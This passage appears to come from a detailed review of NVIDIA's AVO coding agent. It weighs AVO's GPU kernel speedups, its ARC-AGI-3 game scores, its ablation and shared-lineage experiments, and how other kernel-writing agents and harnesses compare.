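Triangle attention comes from AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold keeps a table with one entry for every pair of amino acids in a protein. The entry for the pair (i, j) attends to the entries (i, k) for every k, and the entry for the third side of the triangle, (j, k), adjusts the score. Chen and colleagues used a length of 512, so each head computes 512³ scores, or about 134 million. They varied the head dimension from 8 to 128, which shifts the bottleneck from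 memory traffic to computation. The agent's kernel saved about 5% throughout.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The fused kernel combines several steps of this process and works with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Its 19 test workloads ranged from 1 to 14,107 tokens. Experts rarely receive equal numbers of tokens, so grouped matrix multiplication, which handles several multiplications of different sizes in one launch, is useful in the same kind of layer. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. The agent's kernel was about 10% faster across 20 workloads.

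### Sparse attention

Chen and colleagues describe the fifth kernel as "multiple-sequence-alignment" attention, a term from biology. This appears to be a mistake. Their baseline is the official kernel from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that uses MSA to mean MiniMax Sparse Attention, a method for language models with very long inputs.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method. The first step, which takes little compute, scores the keys in blocks of 128 and selects 16 blocks for each query, always including the block around the query. The second step computes ordinary attention over the selected blocks, so each query attends to at most 2,048 keys.

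By their formulas, full causal attention takes 2N²d operations per query head, and the second step of the sparse method takes 4N × 2,048 × d. The two are equal at 4,096 tokens, and at 32,768 tokens the second step takes an eighth as many operations as full attention. AVO's test covered exactly this range, but MiniMax designed the method for up to a million tokens, where it cuts the computation per token 28.4-fold. The 49% gain therefore applies to lengths at which sparse attention saves relatively little, and it might be different for much longer texts.

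MiniMax's kernel takes one block of keys at a time and gathers all the queries that selected it. According to Lai and colleagues, this allows about 85 operations per byte moved. The usual order, with queries in the outer loop, allows only as many operations per byte as there are query heads in a group. But in MiniMax's kernel, a query's partial results come from up to 16 thread blocks, so the kernel has to write them to the GPU's main memory, and a second kernel combines them.

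An agent could try to reduce this extra traffic, but Chen and colleagues don't describe what AVO changed in any of the five kernels. The hardware may also have helped. MiniMax published its timings for the H800, a Hopper GPU, while AVO ran on a B200. If MiniMax tuned its kernel mainly for Hopper, part of the 49% would come from adapting it to a newer chip.

### Why some gains were so large

Dense attention on the B200 was already close to the hardware limit. In contrast, a kernel that becomes 4.1 times as fast without doing less work must have been running at no more than about 24% of what the hardware allows.

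The obvious explanation for the difference is that cuDNN and FA4 had already had months of expert tuning. NVIDIA's specialists also wrote cuEquivariance, on which the agent gained only about 5%. Flash Linear Attention, by contrast, is an open-source library that covers many kinds of linear attention. Its developers wrote it in Triton, a language whose compiler handles many hardware details. This makes kernels quicker to write and easier to move between GPUs, but gives the programmer less control over the details that AVO's agent spent its week on.

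The pattern is suggestive, but six or seven comparisons can't establish it. Nobody has measured how much work went into each baseline, and other things vary as well:

- The baseline for grouped matrix multiplication was also in Triton, yet the agent gained only 10%. Compilers are probably better at plain matrix multiplication than at a chain of dependent states.
- The B300 was newer than the B200, so outside developers had had less time to adapt to it.
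- The agent had a week for GatedDeltaNet but only a day for the three kernels on the B200.

Knowing what share of the hardware limit each kernel reached before and after would help separate these causes, but Chen and colleagues publish only running times or speedups for the five kernels.

A large gain over a lightly tuned baseline is weaker evidence of exceptional skill, since a human specialist might have found most of it too, but it is more useful to users. A 1.6-fold speedup cuts a kernel's running time by 38%, while AVO's largest lead over cuDNN in the main test cuts it by 3.4%. Few kernels get as much attention from specialists as FA4 does, so an agent that needs only a benchmark and a day of GPU time may be most useful on the others.

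### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

In August 2026, NVIDIA ran the agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to kernels. It consists of 135 small games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

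According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. AI models did very badly at first. Claude Opus 4.6, which was used in the seven-day attention run, scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

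level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median for first-time players who finished the level. A level can score at most 115%, and an unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.

Suppose a game has five levels, and the human figure is 10 moves on each. An AI that needs 10 moves on every level except the fourth, where it needs 20, scores (10/20)² = 25% on that level. Its score for the game is

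(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5) / 15 = 80%.

If it had failed to finish the fifth level, it would have scored 7/15, or 47%.

Only moves in the game count towards the score, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes before each one, but a wrong move lowers its score. In kernel work, the agent could test as often as time allowed. NVIDIA argues that the agent goes through the same loop in both cases, forming a hypothesis, acting, observing the result and revising its view. That is true at a general level, but an agent that relies on experimenting without penalty would not necessarily do well when each experiment lowers its score.

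### AVO's result on the public games

With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100. It used 6,624 moves, 61% fewer than the human reference of 17,135 for the same games (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *VISTA*).

NVIDIA kept the agent, with its memory and supervisor, and built a new interface to the games. Before each move, the model received the grid as text, without images, and a list of available actions. The task has no kernel to improve and no lineage of faster versions, so the result is evidence about the agent and has little bearing on evolutionary search.

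The blog post's subtitle credits the complete system with raising Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Later in the post, NVIDIA cautions that the two numbers do not directly measure AVO's contribution.

The first figure, a verified score of 30.16%, comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's official leaderboard uses 55 semi-private games that outsiders can't see, while AVO played the 25 public ones. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's results for each game that Opus 5 scored 40.68 on the public games in the official setup. Comparing scores on the same games reduces the apparent 70-point gain by about a seventh.

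NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting from ARC Prize, which only had time to test Opus 5 at "High". The official setup ends an attempt once the model has used five times as many moves as a human on a level, and it gives the model much less help remembering what has happened.

### VISTA and other harnesses

A better comparison is with VISTA, a harness that Han and colleagues developed at MIT and that influenced NVIDIA's interface. It gives the model images of the game, stores every frame, and lets the model retrieve and enlarge any part of a past frame. With Opus 5, VISTA also completed all 183 levels and scored 100.

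NVIDIA reports that AVO needed about 12% fewer moves than VISTA's 7,542. The current version of the VISTA paper gives 7,302, which reduces the difference to 9%. This difference doesn't show which harness is better, because the systems differ in their memory, their view of the game and the software that runs the model.

Other systems had reached similar scores before NVIDIA's announcement on August 21. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, Retrodict scored 99.9% on July 19 for $654, and Tycho scored 100% on July 29 for $2,986. NVIDIA's post doesn't include the cost of its run.

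Han and colleagues also tested how much each part of a harness contributes. They started with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the official setup and added one feature at a time:

| Setup | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official setup, with grids as text | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
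| Past frames that the model can inspect | 94.10 |
| Exact color values of pixels | 99.00 |

Images brought the largest single gain, but a feature's value depends on which other features are present. When the researchers put text grids back into the complete harness, the score stayed about the same, although the model used more than twice as many tokens. AVO's perfect score with text alone fits this result. A model seems able to manage without images if it has a good way to keep track of earlier moves.

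NVIDIA ran no comparable experiment with AVO on the games. In its post, NVIDIA suggests that the agent's memory may have reduced repeated exploration, but acknowledges that the run doesn't isolate this effect. It also leaves open whether the supervisor contributed anything.

The model matters as much as the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that VISTA scored 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.9 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 100 for Opus 5. When NVIDIA tried AVO with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the harder games, Sol reached several levels sooner than Opus 5, but Opus 5 needed fewer moves.

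### Public and private games

*ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating scores on the public games as a measure of progress toward general intelligence. Developers can study these games while they design a harness, so they may tailor it to the games, even unintentionally. To make the point, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

The report also shows how unevenly a harness can help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full set. A harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with and without it.

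Training data could also be a problem. Han and colleagues note that the models they used came out after the public games, so the games may have been in the models' training data. The same caution applies to AVO, which used one of those models.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are. The technical report describes them as materially easier than the private games, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The public games were easier for Opus 5, which scored 40.68 on them and 30.16 on the semi-private ones.

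NVIDIA says AVO's result doesn't cover the semi-private or private games. No later AVO score on either set is publicly known, and the community leaderboard did not list AVO in late November 2026.

Another system has since come close to a perfect score on the semi-private games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's tools. Its best score with those tools was 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none".

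This comparison is much better controlled than NVIDIA's because the model and the games stayed the same. It supports NVIDIA's broader argument that the software around a model can determine whether the model succeeds at a long task. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a similar problem with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in an official setup that discarded its reasoning after every move.

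But Astra solved nearly all of the semi-private games without AVO's supervisor or NVIDIA's memory system. AVO's score shows that an agent built for software engineering can also handle unfamiliar games. Simpler harnesses did equally well, so the score is no reason to prefer AVO to them.

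## Tests of which parts of AVO matter

GPT-6 Astra did well on the games without a supervisor like AVO's, but AVO did much worse on GPU kernels when NVIDIA switched the supervisor off. The GPU kernel result comes from one of three experiments added to the current version of the AVO paper. One compares AVO with other search systems, one removes parts of AVO, and one lets several lineages share their kernels. All three use kernels from *FlashInfer-Bench*, not the multi-head attention kernel from the seven-day run, so they are only indirect evidence about that run.

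### AVO against three other search systems

Chen and colleagues compared AVO with K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on three attention kernels, using one H100 and about 11.2 hours per task. One kernel handles decode with GQA, one handles decode with multi-head latent attention (MLA), and one handles prefill with MLA. The model DeepSeek-V3 uses MLA to compress what it stores for each token into 576 numbers. All three kernels have to gather the stored data from scattered pages of memory, as they would on a real server.

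*OpenEvolve* (Sharma, 2025) is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that follows the same loop. Its database keeps the best program for each combination of features, such as length, so it can keep an unusual program that isn't the fastest overall.

Sakana AI, which also made the AI CUDA Engineer, designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer attempts than AlphaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a rule that favors parents with high scores and few offspring. The rule multiplies the weight of a program with n offspring by 1/(1 + n), so of two equally fast programs, one with no offspring is four times as likely to be picked as one with three. If a new program closely resembles an existing one, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful before ShinkaEvolve tests the new program. ShinkaEvolve can also choose among several language models, and it more often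 calls those that have produced large improvements.

*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the language model more control by having it maintain a tree of ideas. Each idea pairs an existing program with a written description of a change to it, and the model gives the idea a priority between 0 and 1. The software takes the idea with the highest priority, and the model writes code for it until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement. The model then adds new ideas, adjusts priorities and deletes branches that look hopeless.

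In one search for an MLA decode kernel, K-Search started with three ideas and first tried processing several heads together. Another idea was to split each text's stored data across several thread blocks. At the 42nd test, the model moved this idea from the top of the tree and put a variant of it under a faster kernel, because it had concluded that splitting would help only there. The search found its best kernel at the 102nd test.

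K-Search was the strongest of AVO's three rivals. AVO's kernels were 33.0% faster than K-Search's on GQA decode, 38.6% faster on MLA decode and 22.0% faster on MLA prefill, with a geometric mean speedup of 31%.

However, AVO beat FlashInfer's expert-written kernels on only 60.4% of the GQA decode workloads and 10.5% of the MLA prefill workloads. The scores in the K-Search paper by Cao and colleagues, where 100 means the same speed as FlashInfer, help explain why. The last column of the table is K-Search's published score multiplied by AVO's lead.

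| Task | ShinkaEvolve | OpenEvolve | K-Search | Estimate for AVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA decode | 27.7 | 44.2 | 76.0 | 101 |
| MLA decode | 34.7 | 39.9 | 47.1 | 65 |
| MLA prefill | 11.3 | 19.5 | 57.4 | 70 |

The estimates are rough because K-Search may have done better or worse on NVIDIA's server than in its own paper, but they fit the shares of workloads that AVO won. AVO's GQA kernel was probably about as fast as FlashInfer's, and its MLA kernels were probably much slower.

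That is still a large advance on earlier results. In FlashInfer-Bench's own tests on a B200, the best MLA kernel from an AI agent was written by GPT-5 and reached 36% of FlashInfer's speed. The result also shows that AVO doesn't reach expert level on every attention kernel in half a day. In the main run, it had a week and could study FA4's source code.

### Whether the comparison isolates the agent

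Chen and colleagues conclude that using the same hardware and amount of time isolates "the variation operator itself as the source of the gains". That conclusion holds only if all four systems used the same language model. AVO ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't name the model behind the other three. In the K-Search paper, all three ran on a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If NVIDIA also ran them on that model, some of the 31% could come from a difference in how well Claude and Gemini write CUDA code.

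The researchers also matched the systems on time, not on tokens or cost. K-Search is usually limited to 120 tests per task. If NVIDIA used the same limit, the 11.2 hours allowed an average of 5.6 minutes per test, including the time to write the kernel. FlashInfer-Bench needs about 1.4 seconds to benchmark a kernel on one workload, or roughly a minute for a few dozen. Most of the time may therefore have been spent waiting for the language model, so the result would depend on how quickly each model answers. OpenEvolve's developer recommends small, fast models for most attempts, because the system needs many generations to make progress.

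It is also unclear whether OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had the full 11.2 hours. Chen and colleagues set AVO's limit to the time K-Search needed and call K-Search the most time-consuming of the three, which suggests the other two finished sooner. But their chart's caption gives 11.22 hours for every method.

Other experiments have held the model fixed, and they support the idea that the search method matters. Cao and colleagues gave K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve the same model and 120 tests each, and ran each system three times. K-Search's average score across four kernels was 2.1 times OpenEvolve's. Most of ShinkaEvolve's GQA candidates scored zero because they were wrong or failed to run, and it used much of its budget building on failed or slow programs. A system that scores every first draft can discard a good idea because of a small bug. K-Search reduces this risk by trying each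 idea several times, and AVO's agent can keep repairing its code until it works.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to the one needed to test AVO. It used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout on a kernel task from Anthropic, where the goal is to finish a computation in as few processor cycles as possible. OpenEvolve, a fixed pipeline, reached 2,740 cycles after 363 tests, while a single agent that managed its own search reached 1,350 after 56. This is good evidence that an agent can beat a fixed pipeline with the same model, although it involves a different agent and kernel.

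An agent that needs fewer tests may not cost less to run, because it does more work between tests. Peng and colleagues therefore tracked both the number of tests and the cost when they compared their agents with OpenEvolve on packing and scheduling problems, using the same models and settings. Their agents matched OpenEvolve's final results with far fewer tests, but whether they also cost less depended on the model and the budget. NVIDIA could settle much of the question about AVO by running all four systems on Opus 4.6 and publishing the token counts.

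### Removing the supervisor or the knowledge base

The NVIDIA researchers also reran AVO without its supervisor and, separately, without its knowledge base. The two tasks were GQA decode on an H100 and the fused mixture-of-experts kernel on a B200. Each run had 24 hours, and the model, tools, tests and GPU stayed the same for each task.

| Version of AVO | GQA decode (μs) | Mixture-of-experts (μs) |
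|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.39 | 327.16 |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 | 484.01 |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 | 373.69 |

Without the supervisor, the final kernels took 88% longer on GQA decode and 48% longer on the mixture-of-experts task. Without the knowledge base, they took 2% and 14% longer.

The supervisor's effect is large even compared with AVO's lead over its rivals. After about 11 hours, AVO's GQA kernel was 33.0% faster than K-Search's. If that AVO kernel was as fast as the one in the table, K-Search's kernel took about 24.5 microseconds. Without its supervisor, AVO produced a kernel that took 34.57 microseconds, despite having more than twice as long to work. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may average over workloads differently, but it suggests that AVO might have lost to K-Search without its supervisor.

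The results on the mixture-of-experts task support the same conclusion. AVO's kernel was 1.604 times as fast as the FlashInfer-Bench reference. If that figure comes from the complete run in the table, the kernel written without a supervisor was only about 1.08 times as fast as the reference, and the one written without the knowledge base was about 1.4 times as fast.

The supervisor matters so much partly because the agent typically gets stuck in three ways, each of which always leaves it an obvious next thing to try. After fixing one compilation error, for example, the agent has good reason to fix the next, even if the whole approach is a dead end.

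To avoid getting stuck, K-Search drops an idea after seven attempts without progress. AVO's agent has no such limit and decides for itself when to give up, so the supervisor steps in when the agent doesn't move on. The supervisor's contribution therefore complicates the argument that AVO does well because the agent controls the whole search.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the supervisor's work was useful. A fixed message telling the agent to try something different might have helped almost as much as specific suggestions. *CORAL* uses a message like this to ask an agent to reconsider its approach after several rounds without improvement. Testing AVO with such a message would show whether the supervisor's review is worth the extra work.

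### What the knowledge base result means

The loss on GQA decode may be small because the model was trained on more material about the H100. That GPU came out years before Claude Opus 4.6, so the training data probably included plenty of code and documentation for it. There was less material on the B200, where the loss was larger. FlashInfer-Bench found a similar gap in older models. When they wrote matrix multiplication kernels in CUDA for the B200, they used older tensor core instructions and failed to use the new Blackwell ones correctly, even when given hardware documentation. Still, the two tasks differ in much more than the GPU, so this explanation is a guess.

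The agent may have needed FA4's source code in the seven-day run. That code was an expert solution to almost exactly the same problem, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat the run without it. Removing only FA4's code and keeping the manuals would be the most informative test.

### How much could be luck

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs for these experiments, so each figure in the table seems to come from a single search. Two searches with the same settings can produce quite different kernels, because the model's answers vary and an early choice can affect all later ones.

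A separate experiment in the paper hints at the size of this variation. The complete system also worked on GQA decode on H100s, and the best of eight runs reached 15.54 microseconds, 15% less than the 18.39 in the table. Those runs had 32 hours instead of 24, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the 2.85-microsecond gap is more than six times the 0.45-microsecond slowdown when AVO had no knowledge base. That slowdown could easily be noise, and the 14% loss on the mixture-of-experts task might be too.

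The supervisor's effect is much harder to dismiss, because it is several times larger and appears on both tasks. Its exact size is uncertain because some unsupervised runs may get stuck in the first few hours while others never do, so their results could vary more than those of the complete system. Repeating each version five times, as Peng and colleagues did, would estimate each version's average more accurately.

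### Eight lineages that share their kernels

The seven-day run followed a single lineage. To test whether a population would help AVO, Chen and colleagues ran eight lineages in parallel for 32 hours. Every four hours, each lineage gained access to the others' kernels and measurements. For comparison, they ran eight lineages that never shared anything. Both groups had the same model, prompts and starting program, and could use up to 256 GPU-hours per task.

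| Task | Best of eight isolated runs (μs) | Eight sharing lineages (μs) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA decode | 15.54 | 14.65 | 5.7% |
| MLA decode | 20.58 | 17.98 | 12.6% |
| MLA prefill | 32.90 | 31.57 | 4.0% |

The sharing lineages produced faster kernels on all three tasks, with running times 7.5% lower on average.

The best of eight isolated runs is a hard baseline to beat because it already benefits from luck. If the running times of finished kernels were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of eight would be about 7% faster than a typical run, even without sharing. If the researchers had compared the sharing lineages with one typical run, they would have credited this 7% to sharing.

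In CORAL, four agents with a shared memory cut the kernel to 1,103 cycles, 18% below the 1,350 that a single agent reached. But the four agents also ran 596 tests, compared with 56 for the single agent, so some of the gain may simply come from more attempts. NVIDIA's design avoids this problem by giving both groups eight lineages and the same GPU time.

It doesn't remove luck entirely, because there was only one group of each kind per task. With the same assumed spread of 5%, two groups of eight isolated runs would often differ by 4% by chance. The gains of 4.0% and 5.7% are therefore weak evidence individually, and the 12.6% gain on MLA decode is stronger. Even if sharing made no difference, the sharing group would come out ahead on all three tasks one time in eight. Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right. Publishing all eight isolated results for each task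 would show the actual spread.

### Combining mechanisms instead of text

Chen and colleagues describe AVO's form of crossover as recombining mechanisms rather than source text. Two designs in the K-Search paper show the difference. K-Search's GQA decode kernel splits each text's keys and values across several thread blocks, and one block then merges their partial results. The OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve kernels use one block for the whole text. The split design was faster for large batches, but the simpler single-block design was often faster when the GPU handled one text at a time.

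Classical crossover would take some lines from one kernel and some from the other. The result would almost certainly fail, because half of the code would write partial results that the other half never merges. A programmer would instead write a kernel that contains both methods and chooses between them based on the input. K-Search's MLA decode kernel similarly uses a single block for short texts and splits long ones. AVO's agent can combine earlier kernels in the same way.

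The shared-population experiment gave the agents more material for such combinations, but the gains don't show that the agents made any. An agent whose lineage had fallen behind could have copied the fastest kernel and continued from there, much as FunSearch restarts its weaker islands from a program that did well on another island. That would improve the final result by moving effort to the most promising kernel, without combining any ideas. Telling the two apart would require tracing the techniques in the final kernels back to the lineages they came from. Chen and colleagues leave to future work a version of AVO that deliberately combines the strengths of several lineages.

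## Other agents set to the same kind of work

NVIDIA's ablations changed parts of AVO and kept the model fixed, so they can't show how much of the result came from the model or what a person could have added by steering the agent. Other groups that had coding agents write GPU kernels in 2026 used different models, simpler and more elaborate harnesses, and sometimes human help.

### A coding agent with only a goal

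The JustGoal researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University or the AI company ModelBest, removed everything specific to kernels from the harness. Their agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1. In a prompt of a few sentences, they named an operation and told the agent to time the existing kernel on a B200, then write one from scratch that was at least 1.2 times as fast, without looking at the existing code. They also suggested a way to check for errors, but supplied no kernel documentation, test software or optimization advice. Each session covered a single input shape.

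The kernels were faster than open-source libraries on eight of ten operations, with average speedups of 1.14× to 2.34×. Compared with the best kernels from specialized agents, they were faster on five of nine operations, practically tied on one, and slower on three. On one of those three, the best kernel came from CAKE, a system in which agents work through a compiler.

The largest shortfall was on FA4's forward pass, the operation AVO had worked on for a week. On average, the JustGoal kernels ran at 0.77 times FA4's speed and AVO's kernel at 1.18 times. The table gives the running times in microseconds.

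| Input | JustGoal | FA4 | AVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, non-causal | 874 | 981 | 699 |
| MHA, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, causal | 544 | 460 | 395 |
| MHA, 1 text of 32,768 tokens, non-causal | 6,710 | 5,930 | 5,270 |
| MHA, 1 text of 32,768 tokens, causal | 4,189 | 3,170 | 2,690 |
| GQA in groups of 8, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, non-causal | 2,277 | 1,558 | 1,336 |
| GQA in groups of 8, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, causal | 2,501 | 960 | 749 |
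| GQA in groups of 8, 1 text of 32,768 tokens, causal | – | 5,750 | 5,410 |
| GQA in groups of 4, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, non-causal | 1,767 | 1,406 | 1,347 |
| GQA in groups of 4, 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, causal | 1,003 | 930 | 751 |
| GQA in groups of 4, 1 text of 32,768 tokens, causal | – | 6,030 | 5,340 |

AVO's kernel was the fastest on every input. On the eight inputs with all three timings, it was on average 1.55 times as fast as the JustGoal kernels.

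The JustGoal results are uneven. AVO's times suggest that causal GQA takes about as much work in groups of 4 as in groups of 8, but one JustGoal kernel took 1,003 microseconds and the other took 2,501. The slower kernel also took longer than its non-causal counterpart, which has about twice as much to compute. Excluding it would raise the average from 0.77 to 0.85. Each input had only one session, so the results depend heavily on luck.

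AVO's lead over FA4 is also larger in these tests than in NVIDIA's paper. On eight non-causal texts of 4,096 tokens, NVIDIA found no clear difference, but AVO led by 40% in these tests. AVO's kernel took 5.27 milliseconds on the longest non-causal text, which matches the peak throughput in NVIDIA's paper, so FA4 probably ran more slowly in these tests than in NVIDIA's. The results support AVO's kernel being faster than FA4, but NVIDIA's tests are the better guide to how much faster.

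The gap between AVO and JustGoal has several possible causes. AVO's agent ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, but it had seven days, a supervisor and FA4's source code. JustGoal's agent had 24 hours per session in the paper's main comparison and was not allowed to read FA4. That ban probably mattered a great deal, because the kernel's design took experts months.

The agent could still change direction on its own when an approach stalled, something AVO relies on its supervisor for. In one 8.9-hour session, it worked on GatedDeltaNet, the form of linear attention that AVO also sped up. The reference kernel took 125 microseconds. The agent's first version, in Triton, took 302, and the agent estimated that Triton couldn't get below about 146. It switched to CUDA and reached 154 after 3.8 hours. It then concluded that the older tensor core instructions were close to their limit and rewrote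 the kernel for Blackwell's new ones. The first rewrite was slower, at 235 microseconds, but after 6.2 hours the agent had beaten the reference, and it finished at about 96.

### The effect of a newer model

Chen, Peng and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two older Claude models, on 12 inputs from four operations. They also tested Kernel Design Agents, a specialized harness from MIT. It includes lessons from production code, guides to profiling tools and a two-agent workflow, and runs the official correctness test during the search. MIT hasn't released all of the harness's prompts, so the researchers rebuilt it from public material. They used FA4 as the reference for the backward pass of attention, and agent-written contest entries for the other three operations.

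| Average speed relative to the reference | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustGoal, one input per session | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| MIT harness, all inputs of an operation per run | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

By this measure, the bare agent improved by a factor of 2.3 and the agent with the MIT harness by a factor of 1.5. The two rows differ in task size as well as harness, so they don't show which setup is better.

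The GatedDeltaNet results distort the change in average speed from one model to the next. With Opus 5, JustGoal's kernels for this operation averaged only 0.19 times the reference speed, half as fast as those it wrote with Opus 4.8. Without GatedDeltaNet, the JustGoal averages are 0.58, 1.03 and 1.13, so most of the improvement on the other three operations came with Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in AVO, but without kernel-specific help, its kernels ran at only about half the reference speed. Opus 4.6 alone would probably not have matched FA4 in a day either.

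*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between models. Five models wrote kernels for 26 tasks on B200s, with the same tools and up to 350 turns per task. Compared with the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task, GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels were 1.31 times as fast and GPT-6 Astra's were 2.68 times as fast. Kernels by human experts averaged 2.33 times as fast. On these tasks, switching from Sol to Astra doubled the speed of the kernels and took them past the experts' average, without any design advice.

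### What a harness adds to the same model

The comparison of three models varied the harness and the size of the task together, so their effects could not be separated. The JustGoal researchers therefore ran all four combinations of harness and task size with Fable 5.1. The agent had to write a kernel either for one input or for every input in an operation's official test set, which contained up to 100 inputs.

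| Speed relative to the reference | One input, JustGoal | One input, MIT harness | All inputs, JustGoal | All inputs, MIT harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, backward pass | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Sparse attention | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Average | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The harness made the kernels 37% faster for whole test sets but slightly slower on average for single inputs. The researchers suggest that a model like Fable 5.1 can optimize one case well but still struggles to divide many cases into groups and handle each group separately.

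Time is another possible reason for the drop from one input to many. Each run had 24 hours, whether it covered one input or a hundred, so agents with many inputs had much less time for each.

AVO's main run falls between the two cases, because one kernel had to serve eight configurations. The backward pass is the operation most like AVO's, and the harness helped with it in both cases. That could be chance, since there was only one run per cell. Still, the average of 1.12 against 1.18 doesn't prove that AVO would work as well without its harness.

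The researchers also added individual tools to JustGoal and tested it on three inputs. An instruction to use Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler, helped most, raising the speeds from 1.08, 0.90 and 1.32 times the reference to 1.28, 1.17 and 1.65. Adding a guide to reading the profiler's reports gave smaller gains than the instruction alone. A two-agent workflow cut the speed on the first input to 0.69 and raised the other two to 1.10 and 1.36.

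The gains of 19 to 30% from a short instruction are surprisingly large, because the agent had already used the profiler without being told to in the GatedDeltaNet session described above. Each figure again comes from one session, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Correctness is a stronger argument for a harness. All 12 of JustGoal's kernels with Fable 5.1 for the four main operations passed an independent test, but only 22 of the 26 kernels for the other operations did. With the MIT harness, an agent can't submit a kernel that fails the official test, although that test can miss errors too.

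### An elaborate harness that stalled

*Ask, Don't Equip*, by researchers at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a harness that may have limited its agent's performance. The researchers first built an autonomous agent modeled on AVO and similar systems. They asked it to write an attention kernel for 26 configurations on an H200 and measured it against FlashAttention-3 (FA3), the version of FlashAttention for Hopper GPUs.

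A fixed program controlled the search. At every step, it started a new session of Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it a summary of the latest profile, extracts from documentation and notes from earlier steps. It also chose one of 16 prepared types of optimization for the model to carry out. After 133 steps, 62 hours and $660 in model costs, the best kernel ran at about half of FA3's speed, and all the progress had come in the first 35 steps.

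The researchers' logs suggest several reasons:

- The search took few risks. All but one of the 133 candidates were correct, but every candidate after step 35 was a small edit of the same design.
- The program noticed that the search had stalled and opened 37 new branches, but 36 of them started from the same version.
- The notes preserved mistakes. One described a limit on registers as definitive, although FA3 doesn't run into it, and later sessions accepted the note without seeing the reasoning behind it.

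In this system, the program chose the type of edit, and each step produced one candidate. AVO instead lets its agent run the search, so this system's failure is better evidence against fixed pipelines than against AVO. The failure still shows that detecting a stall isn't enough if the search then restarts from the same place.

### Ordinary agents with AVO's model

Researchers at the software company SAP came closest to testing AVO's model without AVO's harness. For *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models*, they gave eight Claude Code agents running Opus 4.6 each a B200 and 24 hours to speed up FA4. Models for tables apply attention across the columns and then across the rows, without a causal mask. The attention heads had a dimension of 64, half that of AVO's.

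For column attention, the best agent's kernel was 11 to 14% faster than FA4 on sequences longer than 256, but slower on shorter ones. The agent that wrote it had been assigned to short sequences. For row attention, no agent found an improvement that the researchers could reproduce.

The best kernel combined five changes to FA4. For example, the agent merged two passes over the scores in the softmax and moved the weights to tensor memory in larger portions. It also reduced the number of key and value blocks that the kernel loads in advance.

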